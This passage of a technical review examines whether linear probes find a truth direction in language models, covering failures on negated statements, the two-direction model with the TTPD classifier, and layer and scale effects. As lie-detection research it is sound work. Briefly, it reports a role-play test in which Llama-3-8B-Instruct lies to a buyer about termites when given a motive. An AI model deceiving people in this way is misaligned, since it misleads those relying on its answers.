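Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that there is "still no lie-detector for LLMs", and they kept this conclusion in the journal version (2025). They leave open whether language models represent truth, and conclude that finding out will take better probes.

### How well the results hold up

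Some of the sentences had doubtful labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point to "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is not clearly true. But doubtful labels cannot explain the results on negated facts. The affirmative facts came from the same dataset, and the probes got more than 80% of them right. Random labelling errors also pull accuracy towards 50%, so they cannot push a probe that is right more often than not below 50% unless most of the labels are wrong.

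The type of probe is a more plausible cause. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, Azaria and Mitchell's network has about 1.1 million adjustable weights, and they trained it on roughly 5,000 sentences. A network that flexible might learn accidental patterns. When Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by shuffling the labels at random, the probe reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not simply memorising sentences. But the check cannot show which real pattern the probe had learned. Simpler probes can also fail, as Laubrock's did on negated statements.

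A much bigger limitation is that Levinstein and Herrmann tested only one model, from early 2023. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative sentences transferred to negated ones much better in more capable models, and that the type of probe made little difference in those models. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes results for LLaMA-2-70B. For negated sentences about Spanish vocabulary, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was −0.89, so a probe that relied on probability would have got them badly wrong. Truth probes still often worked on negated datasets like this one.

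Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers is a further weakness. They looked only at the last nine of 60, because they expected a model to judge truth after working out grammar and meaning. But Azaria and Mitchell had already found higher accuracy in earlier layers. Accuracy for Llama-2-7B was 83% at layer 16 of 32 and 71% at the last layer, and for OPT it was 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer. Those figures are for affirmative sentences, but Poulis and colleagues found that middle layers had a similar advantage for negated ones. Their probes, trained on affirmative sentences, ranked negated sentences backwards in layers 4 to 10 but well in the middle layers.

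Moving to an earlier layer does not always help, though. Laubrock read activations two thirds of the way through each network, and the probes trained on simple statements still scored false negated statements higher than true ones, by an average of 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other. The failure on negation is therefore real and not limited to LLaMA 30B, but it does not hold for language models in general.

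### Sensitivity to wording

All these tests train a probe on one kind of sentence and apply it to another, so a failure could come from the probe or the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes by training a new probe for each kind of sentence. They reason that if even that probe cannot separate true sentences from false ones, the model's representation must be poor.

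They took true and false statements from four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's, and reworded them in ways that should not affect how easy they are to judge. They added typos or stray punctuation, put the words in an unusual order, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements and swapped their true and false labels. They measured how unfamiliar the new wording was by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict.

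Probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar. Linear probes, non-linear probes and the model's own answers all showed this decline, which also occurred on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. Translation lowered AUROC even more than the change in perplexity would suggest.

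This supports the case against truth probes, since a systematic representation of truth should survive a few typing errors. But the effect varied widely between models. Haller and colleagues say it held for every model they tested, but their figures for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, show no clear decline on any of the four datasets. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model, had the steepest decline. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, which favors the original wording.

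Negation was the exception. It barely changed perplexity, and the probes separated true from false negated statements as well as they did the originals. Only the model's own answers got worse. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the representation remains reliable under negation, and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found comes from the trained probe.

But a probe trained only on negated statements can succeed by treating an association between a statement's terms as a sign that the statement is false. Haller and colleagues' result is therefore equally consistent with a model that combines "not" with the facts and one that ignores "not". Distinguishing the two requires testing whether a single probe works on both affirmative and negated statements.

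## A middle view: truth is represented together with sentence polarity

Marks and Tegmark trained single probes on statements and their negations together. They also found that a model's activations separate true statements from false ones in both groups, but not always along the same direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace this to two directions, one that tracks whether a sentence is true and another that tracks truth in affirmative sentences but reverses in negated ones. On this view, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones because it learns a mixture of the two directions.

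### Same, perpendicular and opposite directions

Marks and Tegmark projected activations onto their top two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, which are computed without truth labels. Each dataset had one topic and one template, so its statements differed in little besides truth. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

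The direction separating true from false statements varied more. In the 13B model, the top component for city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But at layer 12 of the same model, the true-false direction for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, the number statements grouped by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

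Marks and Tegmark suggest that the result depends on two features: f⁺, which correlates with truth in both datasets, and f⁻, which correlates with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. For city statements and their negations, f⁺ could be truth and f⁻ could be the close association between a city and its country. If the activations vary mostly along f⁺, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If they vary mostly along f⁻, the two directions are opposite, and if both features are prominent, the directions can be roughly perpendicular. For the number statements, a feature for "the first number is bigger" would behave like f⁻, since it correlates with truth in "larger than" statements and with falsehood in "smaller than" statements.

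They think that small models mostly represent surface features and larger ones represent more general concepts such as truth, with concepts like close association in between. This fits the number statements, which separate along a common direction in the 70B model. A similar progression occurs across the layers of the 13B model.

Truth is prominent in these plots partly because the datasets vary in little else. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a similar plot for a 70B Llama model, using a more varied mix of honest and deceptive texts. In that plot, true and false examples overlap along the directions of greatest variation and separate only along directions with less variation. A method that picks out the most prominent feature may therefore find truth in a uniform dataset but miss it in a varied one.

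### Why training on opposites helped

If f⁻ misleads a probe, training on both datasets should help. In the combined data, a high value of f⁻ goes with truth in half the examples and with falsehood in the other half, so f⁻ doesn't help the probe, while f⁺ remains useful in both datasets.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on city statements, with and without their negations, and on "larger than" statements, with and without "smaller than" statements. They then tested each probe on their other datasets. Adding negated city statements raised average accuracy, mainly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. This could just mean that a probe needs training examples containing "not" to classify such statements accurately.

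The number statements are better evidence for the hypothesis. Adding "smaller than" statements also raised accuracy on the other datasets, although number comparisons don't contain "not" and look nothing like most of the statements in those datasets. Number comparisons and Spanish translations seem to have little in common apart from being true or false, yet in the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish vocabulary statements with all three probing methods.

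Text probability does not explain the transfer. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that makes no factual claims. These probes did well on affirmative statements about Spanish vocabulary, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false.

One result doesn't fit. In the 70B model, the simple probe that subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones did poorly when trained on city statements and their negations, but well when trained on both kinds of number comparison. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

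### The two-direction model

These experiments left open whether models have one general truth direction or several narrow ones, perhaps one for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues studied this question using six topics from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark and of Azaria and Mitchell.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Bhopal is in India. (true) |
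| Spanish vocabulary | 354 | The Spanish word "uno" means "one". (true) |
| Chemical symbols | 186 | Indium has the symbol As. (false) |
| Animal classes | 164 | The giant anteater is a fish. (false) |
| Inventors | 406 | Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. (true) |
| Scientific facts | 561 | The moon orbits around the Earth. (true) |

Each statement also has a negated version with "not". The main experiments use Meta's assistant model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Bürger and colleagues read its activations at the final full stop in layer 12, where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group.

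They approximate each activation a by a sum of three vectors:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset. Each topic has two datasets, one of affirmative statements and one of negated statements. The truth label τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

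The sentences about Paris show what the product τp means.

| Sentence | τ | p | τp | Predicted activation, relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The product is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both about Italy. It gives the truth value of an affirmative sentence, or of the claim that a negated sentence denies. So t_P tracks whether Paris is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". On these sentences, that is the same as Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

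Bürger and colleagues find t_G and t_P by least squares, which means choosing the vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the actual activations and the predicted ones. They use equally many statements from each dataset so that no topic dominates. If true and false statements are also balanced, the solution is simple. Let s_A be half the difference between the average true and the average false activation for affirmative statements, and let s_N be the same for negated statements. Then:

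t_G = ½ (s_A + s_N)

t_P = ½ (s_A − s_N)

These equations have a solution for any s_A and s_N, so computing the two directions proves little. The length of t_G matters, as does whether it separates true from false statements on new topics. If a model represented only association, the separation for negated statements would be the exact reverse of the separation for affirmative ones, and t_G would be zero. It would also be zero if the model represented association and "not" only as separate features. So if t_G separates true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, the model has combined these features.

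To test this, Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions on five topics and classified statements on the sixth. They first subtracted the average of each test dataset, which removed differences in topic and wording. Accuracy along t_G was high for both affirmative and negated statements. Accuracy along t_P was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones, as expected if t_P tracks the embedded claim.

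### When a probe trained on affirmative statements fails

The formula also predicts that a difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements will point along t_G + t_P.

A negated statement lies at τ(t_G − t_P) relative to the average of its dataset. Its score is therefore:

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are perpendicular. If they are perpendicular, affirmative statements score τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²). The probe then always works on affirmative statements, which it was trained on, but its result on negated statements depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer.

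Suppose t_G has length 2 and t_P has length 1. In coordinates along the two directions, the probe is (2, 1). "Paris is not in Italy" is true and lies at (2, −1), so it scores 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. "Paris is not in France" is false and scores −3. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths. Its AUROCs are for activations that also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

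| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Affirmative: true, false | Negated: true, false | AUROC on negated statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5, −5 | 3, −3 | 0.97 | works |
| 2 | 2 | 8, −8 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | guesses |
| 1 | 2 | 5, −5 | −3, 3 | 0.03 | inverts |

The AUROC on affirmative statements is above 0.99 in every row, so we cannot predict the result on negated statements from a test on affirmative ones.

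The three rows match what researchers have found. Poulis and colleagues found inverted separation in early layers, which requires t_P to be longer than t_G, and good transfer in middle layers, which requires t_G to be longer. Marks and Tegmark's perpendicular separations correspond to equal lengths. Bao and colleagues count a probe as generalising to negated statements if its AUROC is above 0.5, which by this formula requires only that t_G be longer than t_P.

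Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds a slightly different direction because it also adjusts for how the activations vary within each group. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and equal variation among true and false statements, this direction is the difference of averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes that variation. The cross terms still cancel, and t_G and t_P are compared as before, except that each vector's length counts for less if the vector lies along a direction in which activations vary a lot within each group.

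These scores are relative to the average negated statement. If "not" also shifts that average, accuracy at a fixed cut-off can fall to about 50% even in the first row, where the AUROC is 0.97.

The formula also suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training on negations helped so little. Suppose a share q of the training statements are negated. For perpendicular directions, the probe points along t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P, and the score of a true negated statement is:

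|t_G|² − (1 − 2q) |t_P|²

With lengths of 1 and 2, as in the last row of the table, that score is −3 when none of the training statements are negated. It rises only to −2.76 when 3% are negated, which is about the share in their experiment. It becomes positive once the share passes 37.5%, and at 50% the probe points exactly along t_G. This is only a rough guide to their results, because they trained small neural networks, which can respond more strongly to a few difficult examples than a difference of averages can.

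### How many dimensions truth takes up

Two directions might not be enough, since each topic could have its own truth direction. Bürger and colleagues checked how much truth-related variation the topics share. They subtracted each dataset's average, then averaged its true and false statements separately. This left two points per dataset, which differ mainly in truth.

For the six affirmative datasets, the first principal component explained about 60% of the variation among these points. It would explain only about a sixth if the topics had unrelated truth directions of equal length. With the negated datasets included, the first two components together explained more than 60%, again compared with about a sixth for unrelated directions. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" did not produce a third prominent component.

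The first component was about 30 degrees from t_G (cosine similarity 0.87), and the second was about 22 degrees from t_P (0.93). Because the first component follows the greatest variation, this match suggests that t_G was longer than t_P in this model and layer. But a probe trained on affirmative statements did not separate negated ones accurately, so t_G was probably not much longer.

Up to 40% of the variation lay outside these two components. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so it must have used features that correlate with truth only on that topic. A probe trained in the same way on affirmative and negated statements from all the topics no longer transferred to other kinds of statement, so t_G and t_P had contained most of what those statements shared.

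Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Llama-3-8B (base), LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and the final version of their paper adds Mistral-7B. All are small models from 2023 and 2024. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) extends the analysis to other small models and argues that the number of dimensions depends on the model's knowledge.

### The TTPD classifier

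Bürger and colleagues turned these findings into a classifier called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". It needs equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with labels for both truth and polarity. Training has four steps:

1. Fit t_G by least squares, as above.
2. Use logistic regression to find a direction that points from negated to affirmative statements.
3. Project each training activation onto both directions, which reduces it to two numbers.
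4. Fit a second logistic regression that predicts truth from the two numbers.

The polarity direction in step 2 separates sentences with "not" from sentences without it, whether they are true or false. It differs from t_P, which tracks whether the embedded claim is true. TTPD uses only t_G to separate true from false, and uses the polarity direction to adjust the cut-off, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different ones. Using t_P as well could give higher accuracy, but the classifier would need a reliable estimate of each statement's polarity, since a wrong estimate would reverse the meaning of t_P.

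The first version of the paper, from July 2024, corrected for statement length. Squared projections onto t_G were smaller for statements with more tokens, so Bürger and colleagues multiplied each projection by the square root of the number of tokens. They expected that much longer texts would need a better solution.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of TTPD without this correction. It also reverses the regression in the first step, predicting truth labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict activations from labels. This may affect how well the probe transfers, because predicting the labels adjusts for variation within the training set, much as logistic regression does. A contributor to *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that a similar adjustment improves accuracy on familiar data but makes probes generalise less well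 than a plain difference of averages.

To test TTPD on new topics, Bürger and colleagues trained it on affirmative and negated statements from five topics and tested it on both kinds from the sixth. In the first version, accuracy averaged 93.9% for TTPD (standard deviation 0.3 points over 20 training runs), 94.5% for logistic regression (0.7) and 82.3% for CCS (5.6). The final version also gives 94% for TTPD on factual statements.

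Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on new topics because it was trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. TTPD's separate treatment of polarity gave no measurable improvement there. But TTPD did better on kinds of text missing from the training data, including sentences with "and" and "or".

CCS did much better here than on Levinstein and Herrmann's pairs made with "not", where it was close to chance. The formula shows why such pairs can work. Suppose "Paris is in France" lies at t_G + t_P and "Paris is not in France" at −t_G + t_P, each relative to its group's average. The t_P term is the same in both because they contain the same embedded claim, so subtracting the second from the first leaves 2 t_G. A search for features that reverse between the two sentences should therefore be more likely to find t_G than t_P. It may still find another feature that reverses,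 and the large variation between training runs suggests that it sometimes did.

Bürger and colleagues also tested TTPD on lies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct told in role-play. The 52 scenarios came in pairs, one with a reason to lie and one without, and none included an instruction to lie. In one, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. When asked about bugs, it says it doesn't know of any. Because this lie is a negated sentence, a detector that handles negation poorly could easily misclassify it.

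Bürger sorted 208 replies by hand, leaving 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies in the paper's first version. TTPD classified 95% of these correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The conference slides give 93.8% for TTPD, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The test is small, but it differs greatly from the training data, which contained only short factual statements.

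### One truth direction or several?

On this account, Levinstein and Herrmann are right that a probe trained on affirmative statements may learn something other than truth, and that high accuracy on new topics does not rule this out. The account also supports the view that models represent truth, because a single linear probe can separate true from false statements in both polarities, including on topics absent from its training data. The failure of a probe trained on affirmative statements therefore does not show that the model lacks the information. But a probe needs enough negated statements in its training data to find the direction that both polarities share.

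It is less clear whether that direction is a single feature of the model. Suppose a model had two perpendicular, equally strong truth features, one for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. Their average would still separate true from false in both kinds, so a researcher would find a working t_G even though the model had no shared representation of truth. Accuracy on affirmative and negated statements is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has one truth feature or two.

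Bürger and colleagues found that a third kind of statement, number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separates into true and false along t_G but not along t_P, as if it had no polarity. They therefore prefer to describe the plane by t_G and t_P rather than by one direction for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. If the model had only separate affirmative and negated features, it would be unclear why number comparisons use both equally.

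In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features, some of which could reverse when the text changes, for example from English to French. The reply conceded that the experiments could not rule this out. It cited the transfer to new topics, new kinds of statement and role-play, but agreed that many more tests would be needed.

The same calculation applies if a model has another direction, t_L, that points from false to true in English and from true to false in French. A probe trained on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated English statements would then learn t_G + t_L. On French statements, its signal would be |t_G|² − |t_L|², so it could classify them correctly, perform at chance or reverse the labels, just as a probe trained on affirmative statements can on negated ones.

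Researchers could fix this by adding labelled French statements, but that wouldn't work if the direction reverses on claims nobody can check, because they couldn't label those claims.

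## Does the failure on negation lie in the probe or in the model?

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed their probes for the failure on negated sentences. Bao and colleagues blame the models, because the same kinds of probe work in some models and fail in others. Poulis and colleagues found that the result can also change between layers of a single model. These results suggest that the type of probe matters little. It is less clear whether more capable models represent negation better or just finish processing it by the layer researchers happened to probe.

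Researchers can fix a probe that fails because of a bad choice of layer or training data, but no probe can recover a distinction that the model does not represent.

### The same probes in different models

Bao and colleagues used the six topics from *Truth is Universal*. For each topic, they trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The facts stayed the same, so the test required only an understanding of "not". They tried logistic regression, a difference of averages, a support vector machine (which looks for the widest gap between two groups) and a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. A topic counted as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements was above 0.5.

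They tested four Llama models from Meta, each in a base and a post-trained version, and chose one layer for each.

| Model | Layer, base and post-trained | Successful topics, base | Successful topics, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12 and 13 of 32 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 and 13 of 40 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 and 13 of 32 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 and 33 of 80 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

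The number of successes rises with the models' scores on general benchmarks. Mistral-7B, a model from another company, fits this trend with four successes. Size alone does not explain the trend, since the newer 8B model did as well as the older 13B one. The four types of probe gave nearly the same results in all but the weakest models. If Levinstein and Herrmann's flexible probes had failed because they learned accidental patterns, simpler probes should have done better.

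The threshold of 0.5 is very low, however. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99, and a probe whose direction had no systematic relation to the truth of negated statements would still pass on about half the topics. If each topic were a coin toss, it would pass on at least four of six about a third of the time. Passing on none or all six of the topics is therefore much more informative than passing on four.

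Llama-2-7B may still have a shared truth direction despite the result of zero out of six. On the two-direction account, that result may mean only that the polarity-sensitive direction t_P was at least as long as the general truth direction t_G at the layer tested. So Bao and colleagues are right that whether affirmative training data are enough depends on the model, but their test cannot show whether better training data would have solved the problem.

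### The same model at different layers

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 labelled true statements false and false ones true. From the middle layers on, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

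They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along t_G and t_P at each layer. These shares allow a rough check of the formula from the previous section. Variation along a direction grows with the square of the direction's length, so if the two directions are perpendicular, the ratio of their lengths is the square root of the ratio of their shares.

| Layer | Share along t_G | Share along t_P | Length of t_P relative to t_G | Prediction for negated statements |
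|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | 1.9 | inverts |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 1 | guesses |
| 16 | larger | smaller | below 1 | works |

The ratio at layer 7 is almost the same as in the earlier example, where the lengths were 1 and 2 and the probe inverted. The match is good for such a simple formula, especially since about half of the variation at layer 7 lies along neither direction.

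The early probes must respond to whether the city is in the country named, which is what t_P tracks. Poulis and colleagues' description of them as capturing sentence polarity can't be quite right, because all the negated statements have the same polarity. A probe that detected only polarity would give these statements similar scores, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires the probe to score false negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", above true ones, such as "Paris is not in Italy".

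Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this. Layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues think the two-dimensional pattern found there reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth in language models. Truth directions from early layers differ from those from later layers, which are similar to one another. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false were opposite for city statements and their negations in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally the same.

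The later direction is not specific to sentences with "not". At layer 25, a probe trained only on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements. One set was entirely negated, and since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the probe must have scored at least 0.88 on it.

### Could the effect of scale be an effect of layer?

Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its post-trained version at layer 13. If t_G and t_P become equally strong at about the same depth in the base model as in the version Poulis and colleagues tested, both layers are close to that point. Small differences between topics would then decide which ones the probes succeed on, and success on four out of six would be unsurprising. A few layers later, the same probes might have succeeded on all six. The same may be true of Llama-2-13B, which Bao and colleagues probed at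 layer 13, one layer after the layer where Marks and Tegmark found roughly perpendicular directions.

The method for choosing the layer may not have favored layers where true and false statements separate in the same direction with and without negation. Bao and colleagues used the same criterion as Bürger and colleagues, the gap between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group. Suppose this ratio is calculated separately for affirmative and negated statements. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the squared distance between the true and false averages is proportional to |t_G|² + |t_P|² in both cases. The ratio can therefore be as high at a layer where the two directions are opposite as at one where they match.

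Pooling affirmative and negated statements before computing the ratio would work better. t_P then cancels out of the averages and counts as variation within the groups instead, so the ratio is higher in layers where t_G is strong. Bao and colleagues used both kinds of statement, as well as sentences with "and" and "or", but their description doesn't make clear whether they pooled them.

For Llama-2-7B, the ratio peaked clearly only for Spanish vocabulary, and true and false statements on the other five topics were barely separated. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results with this model at layer 16, so layers 12 and 13 may have been too early. Poulis and colleagues also report consistently strong transfer between affirmative and negated city statements in all four models they tested, including one with only 2 billion parameters. A small model can therefore represent the truth of negated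 statements, at least about cities.

But layer choice cannot fully explain the failure. Laubrock's probes trained on simple statements still inverted on negated ones two thirds of the way through two base models. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, true statements scored higher than false ones in the same test at the same depth, by 0.69 standard deviations in one model and 3.05 in the other. Model size and layer had not changed, so fine-tuning must have changed how the models represented the statements at that depth.

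Levinstein and Herrmann's results are also hard to explain by depth alone. Their probes failed in the last 13% of LLaMA 30B's layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, transfer to negated statements was still good about 90% of the way through the layers.

Bao and colleagues varied the model but used one layer for each, while Poulis and colleagues varied the layer but tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Separating the effect of the model from that of the layer would require testing every layer of every model. Ideally, the models would differ in size but come from one generation, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, because newer models also differ in their training data.

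If probes trained on affirmative statements start to work on negated ones at, say, layer 18 of the smallest model, much of the apparent effect of scale comes from the choice of layer. If they fail at every layer, the models themselves differ. Picking each model's best layer from the test results would make every model look better than it is, so the researcher should choose the layer using five topics and test it on the sixth. Training a second set of probes on both kinds of statement would show whether a model that fails lacks a direction shared by both kinds or has one that training on affirmative statements alone misses.

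### Asking the model to judge

The results above come from statements presented on their own, but researchers would often want to read activations during a conversation. Poulis and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. They read the activation at the final colon.

When Poulis and colleagues added a question to the statements, the truth directions in the early and middle layers had little in common with those for the statements alone. For simple and negated city statements, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained without the question also did much worse at some layers on activations recorded with it. Different wordings of the question, however, gave very similar directions.

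The position of the token affects the direction, and a request to judge the statement adds to the effect. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out "Answer", and read the activation at the statement's full stop, the direction was close to the original, so the question alone doesn't cause the change. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a meaningless sentence, "Green table running bright", the direction did change, though less than with a real question. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference.

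Including the question can also improve transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to city statements without the question, but their average AUROC was 0.96 on the same three sets as before when it was included.

A truth direction is thus specific to both a layer and a position in the prompt. A probe that handles "not" correctly when applied at the end of a bare statement may fail at the start of a model's reply, so it needs testing there too.

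### How "not" affects an answer

Probes can show that a model has combined "not" with a fact, but not how it did so. To find out, researchers switch off or replace parts of the network while it processes a sentence and see how its output changes.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six base models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each sentence had an affirmative version with "indeed" instead of "not". For each of the 648 pairs, they compared the scores each model gave to two possible next words, such as "dog" and "frog".

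They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moved the balance between the two words in the right direction. The last column of the table gives accuracy on negated sentences with attention in the later layers switched off.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Negated accuracy (%) | Negated, late attention off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 97.4 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
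| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3 | 95.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

Adding "not" nearly always shifted the models' predictions in the right direction, but often too little to change the answer. Suppose a model assigns "frog" 100 times the probability of "dog" after "indeed", and 5 times the probability after "not". The model counts as sensitive to "not", although its answer is still wrong. High sensitivity therefore doesn't show that a model has worked out the right answer.

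Zhou and colleagues argue that the models process negation correctly, but other mechanisms in later layers overshadow the result. Attention in those layers promotes words associated with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian", whether or not the sentence contains "not". To test this, they stopped late layers from gathering information from the rest of the sentence by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. The last token of the prompt already gives these two 64% to 80% of its attention, so the change is less drastic than it sounds.

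In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this from layer 17 onwards raised accuracy on negated sentences by 17 points. By that layer, accuracy on affirmative sentences had almost reached its normal level. The late attention was therefore making the answers to negated sentences worse.

But the intervention removed only 18% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer using the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. The override is real, but it doesn't account for most of the errors. A more selective intervention might remove more of them, since this one switched off all the attention from a given layer onwards.

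Next they traced how Llama-3.1-8B processes "not". By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly, from the activation at "amphibian", whether "not" came before that word. Attention around layer 14 then carried information about the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt, and accuracy fell sharply when they switched off this attention.

They read this information by converting the output of each attention layer into the words it makes more or less likely. For "not gas", the attention output promoted "solid", and for "not located near the ocean", it promoted "inland". Another language model searched the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers and found at least one that fitted the negated phrase in over 80% of examples. In over 30%, the same layers made words related to the original concept less likely. With 90 words to search, some matches are probably coincidences,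 so the high percentages alone are weak evidence. However, both kinds of match were most common at layer 14, where the interventions also had a large effect.

These layers fit well with truth-probe results on the post-trained version of the same model. "Not" reaches the phrase it negates by layer 4, but probes trained on affirmative statements still invert on negated ones up to layer 10. Between those layers, the model has information about both the fact and the negation but has not combined them, so truth is the exclusive-or of two separate features. The shared truth direction overtakes t_P between layers 12 and 16, a range that includes layer 14, where attention carries the negated phrase. The tasks differ, though, since the truth probes concern whether a complete statement is true and the other results concern the choice of the next word.

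Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, also locate the processing of negation in the middle of the network. They studied GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model with 12 layers, and found that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 had the most influence. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer that carry information between tokens.

The scoring makes the results hard to interpret. It compares the probability of the same word after an affirmative and a negated prompt, and counts a failure if "not" makes the word less likely. On sentences about capital cities, this gives a failure rate of 100%. But "France" should become less likely when "Paris is the capital of" changes to "Paris is not the capital of". On average, "not" cut the probability of the target word in these sentences to about an eighth of its original value, which looks more like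 success.

Switching off the most influential heads made the target words even less likely after "not", so the heads may simply support the affirmative answer. On a separate set of 360 pairs of more natural sentences, the effect was tiny and went the other way, with the average score falling from 0.762 to 0.755. The study gives some evidence about where in GPT-2 "not" has an effect, but little about whether the model handles it correctly.

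### Why models repeat the answer they should reject

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city other than Madrid would be a suitable answer. When a model had answered the question correctly without the negation, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

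Such questions are odd, and an assistant might reasonably take "not" for a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but this misreading may still have raised the rates.

In the Gemma 3 family, the failure rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion. This comparison uses the models' answers rather than their activations, so it does not depend on the choice of layer. It is evidence that scale affects how models use negation, though not necessarily how they represent truth.

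Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more often it also answered "Madrid" to the negated question. Greater confidence should instead have made the right answer easier to exclude.

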